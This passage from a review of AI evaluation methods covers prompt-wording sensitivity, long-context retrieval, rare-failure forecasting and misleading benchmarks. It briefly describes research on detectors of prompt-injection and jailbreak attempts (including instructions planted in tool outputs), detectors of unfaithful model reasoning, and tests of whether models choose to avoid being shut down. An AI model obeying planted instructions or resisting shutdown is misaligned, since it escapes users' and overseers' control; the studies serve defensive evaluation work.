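They accepted a change if it preserved the correct answer and everything the model needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples of each combination of benchmark and change, and three experts labelled 35 examples of each of the riskier combinations. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept the crucial information. The check is weakest for paraphrases, because GPT-4o both wrote them and helped judge them.

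The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
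| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing changes hurt every model's performance. Padding did far more harm to the open-weight models, which anyone can download, than to the two commercial ones, both from 2025. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may tidy up a question when paraphrasing it, making it easier. An evaluator who tests only machine-written paraphrases may therefore be using a milder test than real users' questions would provide. Some pairs of changes also did far more harm than single changes, lowering Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to 45% on exam questions from many subjects.

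The "worst wording" can be chosen once for the whole test or separately for each question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, but misses a different 20 each time. Its worst-case score is 80% if the same wording is used for every question, but 60% if the worse wording is chosen for each question. The first score suits a company that uses one template for every customer. The second suits a service whose users write their own prompts, since any of them may use a wording the model handles badly. The table gives scores of the first kind, so it is little guide to how often an individual question has some wording that makes the model fail.

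Rewording can also change which model looks best. A single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this includes swaps between nearly tied models. The rank correlation is more informative (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). It was 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and blank lines when the prompt contained no worked examples. If one model fell three places and the others kept their order, it would be 0.66. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the order mostly unchanged, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

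Paraphrases seem to disturb rankings less. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes paraphrasing nearly all of 53,966 benchmark questions while keeping the answer choices in their original order, so that only the phrasing changed. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), summarising the result in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, say that scores often fell but rankings stayed stable.

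Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to hold fixed, so it is harder to tell whether two prompts mean the same thing. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores its novelty. Across six wordings of the prompt, the rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. In one wording, the creature had "evolved" there, which may be a hint rather than a paraphrase. Each model also wrote only ten responses per reworded prompt, so some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance.

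### Moving the facts in a long document

People now give models whole books or case files and ask about details, so the allowed set has to cover where those details appear. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted ten invented facts into shortened versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and tested four models on them. They filled each model's input to its maximum length and arranged the facts in nine ways. The table shows the share of facts each model found in four of these layouts.

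| Where the facts lie | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 90% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Mostly near the two ends | 80% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Around the middle (normal curve) | 80% | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| Around the middle, with some far away (Lorentzian curve) | 80% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

When the facts are spread evenly, Claude is clearly the weakest model and ChatGPT ties for the best. In the Lorentzian layout, ChatGPT finds none of the facts and Claude finds half of them. If an evaluator tests only one layout, the choice of layout determines which model looks fragile.

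The individual scores are unreliable, though. Each one comes from ten facts in a single quiz, and the model answered the whole quiz in one response, so one bad response could lose all ten. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili calculate odds of about 1 in 100,000 that ChatGPT's swing from ten out of ten to zero was chance, but they treat the ten answers as independent. Claude's jump from 0% to 50% between two layouts that both favour the middle also suggests that results from a single quiz are noisy. The models also read different amounts of text, up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) for DeepSeek and a million for Gemini.

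The choice of loss matters here too. The quiz also included questions that the text did not answer, to test whether models would make something up. A model that answers "not mentioned" to everything gets full marks on these questions. ChatGPT scored 100% on them in the Lorentzian layout, where it had found none of the facts.

### Telling a wording effect from chance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent try. Its chance of being right on all ten tries is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. An evaluator who uses a different wording for each try and counts only questions with ten correct answers will report a fall from 90% to 35%, even if wording has no effect. With five tries, the score would be 59%. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right would still score 90% after ten tries.

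A worst-of-*k* score, which counts only the worst of *k* tries, mixes sensitivity to wording with ordinary randomness. Some papers use such scores without any rewording, as *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does for repeated answers to mathematics problems. To isolate the effect of wording, the evaluator should also run the original wording *k* times. If a model scores 90% on a single try, 30% on the worst of ten wordings and 35% on the worst of ten repeats of one wording, rewording accounts for only five of the 60 points lost.

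*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) compares how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is run twice with how often it changes when the order of the answer labels is reversed. For six of ten models, reversing the order changed significantly more answers than repetition did. Three of the other four changed their answers on 13% to 16% of identical repeats, which was enough to hide an order effect that had appeared with randomness turned off.

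Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, which matters for their most striking claim, that changes in wording can account for up to half of the variation in a model's performance. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{question}]\big)}_{\text{some questions are harder}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{question})\big]}_{\text{answers change between wordings}}$$

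The second term made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. But for the model that is right 90% of the time on every question, whatever the wording, a test with ten wordings would put about 90% of the variance in the second term, even though wording has no effect on the model's accuracy. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

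An evaluator can separate the effect of wording from random variation by using several wordings and running each one several times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out a design with separate terms for the question, the wording and the repeat run. In this design, the wordings must all keep the same task, answer format and scoring. Random variation can be large. It made up 10% to 34% of the variance in output in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

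Chance can even affect results more than the shift being studied. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They altered 14,996 pieces of reasoning in ways that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrasing or reordering steps, and counted how often the verdict changed anyway. Over 80% of the changes came from the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Before the experiment, they predicted that the shift alone would change more than 25% of verdicts, but it changed 5% for an existing detector and 7.4% for their own.

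Their own detector, trained to resist shifts, scored 0.72 on their overall measure, compared with 0.67 for the best existing detector run with one seed. Combining four seeds of an ordinary detector gave 0.71, so simple averaging could achieve most of the gain. When they moved existing detectors to new subjects, models or languages, the detectors also became clearly worse at telling faithful reasoning from unfaithful, and averaging over seeds doesn't fix this because it makes verdicts more consistent without making them correct.

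### Whether good performance brings robustness

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness largely comes with skill, because a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy however someone phrases it. If so, evaluators could skip much of the search for worst cases. The researchers ran nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that combined paraphrases, random characters, different numbers of worked examples and two levels of randomness. They called a model robust on an example if all 24 answers agreed.

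Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. When judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, every model was right 95% to 97% of the time and gave 24 matching answers on 81% to 94% of reviews. Accuracy and robustness were far lower on graduate-level science questions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared robustness with what chance would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time in each configuration, independently of the others, all 24 answers will be right 48% of the time. Real models did much better than this baseline, but the baseline assumes that every review is equally hard. A model that is always right on 97 of 100 reviews and always wrong on the other three would have the same accuracy and be perfectly robust. Beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on hard examples, which is unsurprising, but not that skill removes sensitivity to wording.

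The strong correlation also depends on comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones, and it is much less useful for choosing between two models on one task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were within a point of each other in accuracy, yet the larger was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. The paper also reprints results from a benchmark of questions about financial tables, where the least accurate model, at 4%, had the highest robustness score because it failed almost every time and was therefore consistent.

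Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer evidence against the general claim. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each, and also received five paraphrases of every task. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues used

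$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. One that succeeds in four of five scores only 0.36.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on the research tasks. Most agents handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, but many still did worse after a simple rewording of the instructions.

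The two findings are compatible because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly studied short answers, while an agent has to get a whole chain of steps right. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. High accuracy is therefore decent evidence of consistency on short, easy questions but weak evidence of it for agents. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test commercial models, deliberate attacks or tool use, and their 2,400 answers per model and dataset are too few to measure failures that occur once in a million prompts.

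### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a model handles a million randomly chosen prompts without failing, its failure rate could still be about 3 in a million, which would mean 30,000 failures over ten billion prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test prompt by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. A prompt that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. Their method has four steps:

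1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by collecting many answers.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
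4. Extend the line to rarer prompts than any in the test.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Suppose the highest probability of failure is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by the same proportion, here a third (from 6 to 4). The forecast for the worst prompt is then a failure probability of about 1 in 460 among 10,000 prompts, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million.

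The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If a million prompts are each run once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of any failure across all prompts.

To check the method, the researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the actual result for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell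 curve to all the scores.

In a second check, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose badly was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasting matters most for questions where no test instructions had pushed that probability above 50%, and on those their forecast was off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

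No check covered a gap of more than three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later ones, which is rarely the case in real evaluations. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example to show a large error, but the forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

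They trace the errors to three causes. The highest scores in a small sample are partly luck, which tends to make the forecast too high. The true line may also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious problem is that the sample may lack a rare kind of prompt that causes most of the trouble. To show this, they built a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid, and 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. A test set of 96 grids has an 87% chance of containing no trap-filled grids, while a set of 1,920 contains about three on average. A forecast based only on the easy grids cannot predict what happens on the trap-filled ones.

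This may explain why the original checks went better. Jones and colleagues generated each set of prompts with one automated procedure, whereas real users make many different kinds of request. A later test has the same weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of queries based on the other 30%, but the set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. If the researchers split it at random, nearly every request in the larger part also had a paraphrase in the smaller one.

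Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In the grid game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They recommend checking the retrained model with measurements not used in training, since a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

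The alternative to extrapolation is to produce rare failures more often and correct the estimate for this, as importance sampling does for driving systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model's answers partway through, spends more of the remaining computation on those that seem to be heading for a failure, and estimates the original probability from the result. This avoids extrapolation's assumption of a straight line, but it deliberately produces many failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could be dangerous if the failures are severe and the system can act on the world.

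Evaluators also need a suitable way to score estimates of a rare event's probability. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-12}$, which looks almost perfect, but its error on a logarithmic scale is infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

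Even a perfect estimate of a failure rate applies only to the mix of prompts used to produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with the mix of prompts as well as with the model. An evaluator who reports a one-in-a-million failure rate should therefore state the mix of prompts it refers to.

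## How the choice of benchmark can make a fragile system look robust

Searching for a worst case takes time and skill, so many evaluators use a ready-made benchmark instead. A robustness benchmark usually contains data from a new source, such as a hospital or wildlife camera that supplied none of the training data. Evaluators treat the score on these data as a sign of how the system will cope with unfavourable conditions in general. This in effect reduces the allowed set to a single distribution, which someone else chose, often because the data were available.

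### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* reported that models that do better on familiar data (new cases from the same source as the training data) usually do better on shifted data too. The correlation was strong for a wide range of models and held for satellite images, wildlife photographs, variants of two standard image collections, and a synthetic task of judging how an object is positioned.

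The points lie close to a straight line only after a transformation. Researchers convert each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for this conversion, a set of models has accuracy on the line if, for every model,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\right| \le \epsilon$$

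for some positive slope $a$ and a small $\epsilon$. If $a$ is 2, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data has about 84% on shifted data, and a model with 84% has about 69%. Both lose a lot of accuracy, but they stay in the same order.

Many researchers found this reassuring. If models relied heavily on spurious correlations, the ones that exploited them best would do better than other models on familiar data but worse on new data. This rarely happened, so such correlations seemed to do little harm in practice, and it seemed that a developer who wanted robustness could just improve ordinary accuracy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) had already given a similar impression. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test bench of seven datasets that each combine several sources, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed for robustness.

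### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation. They argue that the better models keep their lead because most benchmarks contain no shift that makes the shortcuts harmful.

The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. If an evaluator tested this model at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, it would do well because the tubes would still be there. It would fail on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

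A benchmark can reveal such a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the answer changes enough. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, states in words that the spurious correlation must either reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold.

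A small example shows why the word "sufficiently" matters. Suppose a model classifies handwritten digits, coloured red or green, by whether they are below 5. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every dataset. Colour gives the right answer 85% of the time in the training data, but that figure can change in other datasets. The table compares a model that uses only shape, a model that uses only colour, and one that uses shape for a random half of the images and colour for the rest.

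| How often colour is right | Shape only | Half and half | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (familiar data) | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

A benchmark in which colour is right 80% of the time contains a real shift, and both models that use colour lose accuracy on it. But the colour-only model still scores highest, and the ranking changes only when colour is right less than 75% of the time. At 60%, colour is still better than guessing, so the correlation has not reversed, but relying on it now lowers a model's ranking. Real models combine features instead of alternating between them, so the point at which the ranking changes depends on how noisy each feature is.

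Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their conditions to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They list the few that meet the conditions and suggest finding more by looking for outside events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

Colored MNIST, a well-known set of coloured digits much like the example, can pass because its makers control the colours. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three parts. The link between colour and answer in the first two parts is reversed in the third. Standard methods scored well on the first two parts and badly on the third, so averaging the three scores would hide much of the failure.

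The way developers choose their final model can make this worse. Many train several versions and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out familiar data, which in the example is the colour-only model. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) tested models chosen this way on Colored MNIST, and the accuracy of standard methods collapsed on the data where the link between colour and label is reversed.

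"Misspecified" is a strong word for the benchmarks that fail the audit. If the next hospital resembles the benchmark, the model that uses every available correlation is the best one to buy, and an evaluator can use the benchmark to identify it. The criticism applies when an evaluator uses the benchmark as a worst case. A benchmark on which out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't rise with in-distribution accuracy isn't necessarily a good one either, since random labels would also remove that correlation.

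### Large subsets on which better models do worse

Even when a benchmark includes the harmful shift, averaging the results can obscure its effect. Suppose three models have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar data. On 60 of 100 new images, their accuracies stay the same. On the other 40, a misleading background lowers them to 60%, 50% and 40%. Their overall accuracies on the new images are then 66%, 68% and 70%, so the model that did best on familiar data still ranks first, although it does worst on the images with misleading backgrounds.

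Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in seven standard tests. Their method, OODSelect, needs no information about the cases except which models got them right:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same data, with different architectures, starting points and settings, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data.
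2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on each shifted case.
3. Divide the models at random into three groups, with 60%, 20% and 20% of them.
4. Choose a subset size $S$, and give every shifted case a weight between 0 and 1. Using the first group of models, adjust the weights to make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the weighted cases as low as possible.
5. Use the second group of models to choose the settings of the search, and the third to measure the final correlation.

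Step 4 minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{familiar accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the weighted cases}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of case $j$. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

For each test, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for more than a weak correlation. The last column gives the correlation for a subset of the same size, made up of the cases that the most models got wrong.

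| Test | Shifted cases | Largest subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
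| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For the chest X-rays, a plot in the paper gives −0.60 at the same size. All seven tests show accuracy on the line when scored as a whole, and so do random subsets of these sizes.

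The evidence is strongest for X-rays and comments. The pattern is even clearer in smaller subsets of the X-rays, with a correlation of −0.99 in a subset of 30,000. The sketches and the slides from hospital 5 are less convincing because their rank correlations are positive. A few extreme models may be producing the negative figures there, since rank correlation is less sensitive to such models.

The comparison with the hardest cases addresses the worry that OODSelect merely collects difficult or mislabelled ones. It works well for the X-rays, the comments and both sets of slides. For the wildlife and everyday photographs, the hardest cases themselves give a slightly negative correlation, and the difference from OODSelect's subset is within the margin of error. The comparison is not very informative for very small subsets, where the correlation for the hardest cases is usually exactly zero,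 presumably because every model gets all of them wrong.

### Whether the selection proves too much

With two models, a search that can discard any cases can easily find a subset that breaks the pattern. Suppose that of 100 images, both models are right on 60, both are wrong on 10, only the better model is right on 20, and only the worse model is right on 10. Overall, the better model leads by 80 to 70. If the search discards 11 of the 20 images that only the better model got right, the worse model leads by 70 to 69 on the remaining 89.

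The subset percentages are therefore easy to misread. The 77% for chest X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of individual X-rays. In the two-model example, the worse model has an advantage on only 10 of the 89 remaining images, and the search kept the other 79 because it didn't have to remove them. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose, since −0.99 is compatible with a drop of 20 points or of one.

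Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have several answers to the charge that selection makes the result inevitable. The best is that they measured the final correlations on models that were not used to choose the subset. If weaker models had been right on the selected cases by luck, the pattern would not have carried over to new models. The researchers also repeated the test with different architecture families in the selection and test groups, and the conclusions held, though the correlations changed in strength. The method also doesn't always succeed, since for the sketches it found only a small subset with a barely negative correlation.

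Subsets of different sizes also share more cases than expected by chance. Choosing the images least like the training images, by contrast, often left the correlation positive, so unfamiliar appearance doesn't account for the result.

These answers make luck an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that spurious correlations are the cause. The X-ray datasets, for example, come from sources with different annotation guidelines. If the new hospital labels certain borderline images differently, the predictions of a model that has learned the old guidelines well will differ from those labels more often than a poor model's. Better models would then score lower on these images without using any shortcut. Comparing with the hardest cases only partly rules out this explanation, because weaker models may get many of the disputed images right.

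It would help to know what the selected cases have in common, but the descriptions give little detail. One category of lung-lining condition appears in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the X-rays. An automated description for everyday photographs included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers say these automated descriptions were not consistent or robust.

Another objection is that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across a whole new dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a social bias, such as a link between gender and occupation, can exist in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on that link will score well overall but fail the people who don't fit it. As with any worst subpopulation, this subset belongs in a worst-case test if those people could make up a larger share of users.

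The subsets are also specific to the kind of model used to select them. When the researchers tested models that learn from both images and text, without training them on the benchmark's own data, the correlations on the selected images were positive again, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. Even so, the result means that an evaluator shouldn't assume a subset chosen with one population of models is a worst case for another.

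### The choice of tasks

Many benchmarks average the scores from several tasks, so a model's overall score depends on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the results of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, and six different models came first depending on the selection. When the researchers compared the top three or the top five models, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed.

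Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare nine training methods for systems that combine inputs such as video and sound. A method called MBCD had the highest average accuracy at recognising kitchen activities from video and audio (64.9%, against 59.8% for ordinary training). It came last of the nine at diagnosing motor faults, with 69.1%, slightly below ordinary training.

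Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, but the size of the gain also depends on the task. In sentiment analysis, the best method beat ordinary training by one percentage point. In fault diagnosis, the best method beat it by more than eight points and reached 78.2%, while a model trained directly on the target data reached 99.9%. Someone who tested only sentiment analysis would conclude that robust training isn't worth the effort.

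An evaluator who can't run every task may want a small set that ranks models the same way as the full set. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compared ways to choose such a set without first running the models. One method, farthest-first selection, describes each dataset by a list of numbers, such as its size and statistical properties. It starts with the dataset least like the average, then repeatedly adds the dataset farthest from its closest match among those already chosen.

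For time-series classification, the best selection strategy needed only five of 112 datasets to produce a ranking that had a 0.95 correlation with the ranking from all 112. Several strategies also beat random selection on 57 language tasks, but they were hardly better than random on 30 recommender-system datasets. These methods assume that datasets with similar descriptions favour similar models, which may not be true.

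A correlation of 0.95 can still hide the difference a buyer cares about. If the best of ten models falls to third and the next two each move up one place, the rank correlation is still 0.96.

More importantly, these methods are designed to preserve an average ranking, which is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose a model does well on 100 of the 112 datasets and fails on the other 12. A random selection of five has a 56% chance of including none of the 12. A selection designed to reproduce the average ranking may do no better, because the failures have little effect on that ranking. Five datasets can be enough to choose a generally good model, but an evaluator looking for its weaknesses should use the effort saved to test it on the datasets most likely to expose them.

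### Test sets filtered to defeat one model

Benchmarks become too easy as models improve. One way to make a hard test set is to run an existing model on a large collection of examples and keep only those it gets wrong. ImageNet-A, which Dehghani and colleagues mention among later ImageNet-based robustness tests, consists of photographs that one standard classifier, ResNet-50, misclassified.

Filtering lowers the score of the model used for it more than that of any other model. Suppose models A and B each get 20 of 100 images wrong, including 10 that both get wrong. Model C gets 30 wrong, including 12 of A's errors and 12 of B's. A copy of A retrained with only a different random starting point also gets 20 wrong, including 15 of A's errors and 10 of B's.

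| Model | All images | Only images A got wrong | Only images B got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| A, retrained | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 40% |

C, the worst model overall, beats A by 40 points on the images that A got wrong. If the evaluator had filtered with B instead, B would have come last. Even the retrained copy of A appears to improve by 25 points, because the filter selected images that A got wrong, some of them only by chance.

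Leaving A out of the comparison is not enough, because every other model's score still depends partly on how much its errors resemble A's. A model with a similar architecture or similar training data will look more fragile than an unrelated one. The filtered set can also exaggerate progress over time, because new designs tend to make different mistakes from the old model and so score higher on the set even if they make just as many mistakes overall.

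A fairer method is to keep every image that at least one of the compared models got wrong. For A and B, that leaves 30 images, and each model is right on 10 of them. This discards only images that both got right, so neither gains an advantage. But the set favors any model added later, because it leaves out images that only that model gets wrong. The evaluator therefore has to filter the full collection again for each new model.

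Filtered sets are still useful for finding the kinds of cases that cause trouble. But the error rate on such a set, like the error rate on a subpopulation made up entirely of errors, does not estimate worst-case risk.

### Datasets that reward recognising the dataset

Some benchmarks merge many smaller datasets and split each one between training and testing, so the test cases are new but come from the same sources as the training data. This matters most when the correct answers differ between sources. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only ordinary office emails, a system can score well by learning how their formatting differs.

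In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. The classifiers read a language model's internal activity while it processes the prompt. The benchmark merged 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. After Fomin combined two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones.

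Under the usual method, which splits the prompts at random into training and test sets, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B scored a malicious prompt higher than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. Fomin then trained the classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. The figure fell to 91.2%, which means the classifier ranked 22 times as many pairs in the wrong order.

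| Language model | Prompts divided at random | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 99.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 91.2% |

The method also affects which model looks best. Llama comes last when Fomin divides the prompts at random, but is a close second when he leaves out whole datasets.

The averages don't show the large differences between datasets. With Llama, the classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset it had never seen, which contained instructions planted in the output of software tools, but with the smaller Qwen model it detected none.

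A separate classifier could name the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the source was available as a shortcut. This doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the whole drop in performance on left-out datasets. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some type of attack, which would make the test harder even for a classifier that used no shortcut. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, performance hardly changed, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, didn't eliminate the drop.

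A company that wants to install such a classifier may care less about the cause of the drop than about its size, because the company's prompts will come from a source that was not in the training data. Even the lower figure isn't a worst case, because it was measured on prompts from existing collections, and an attacker would adapt to the classifier.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found a similar problem in detectors meant to notice when an image is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Benchmarks supply several datasets of these unfamiliar images, and developers often use some of the images to adjust the detector.

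Lee and Kang scored each detector twice on the same images, first after fitting it on other images from the same unfamiliar dataset, and then after fitting it only on the other unfamiliar datasets. The table shows how often the detector ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. The classifiers were trained on either ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

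| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All of the classifier's features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

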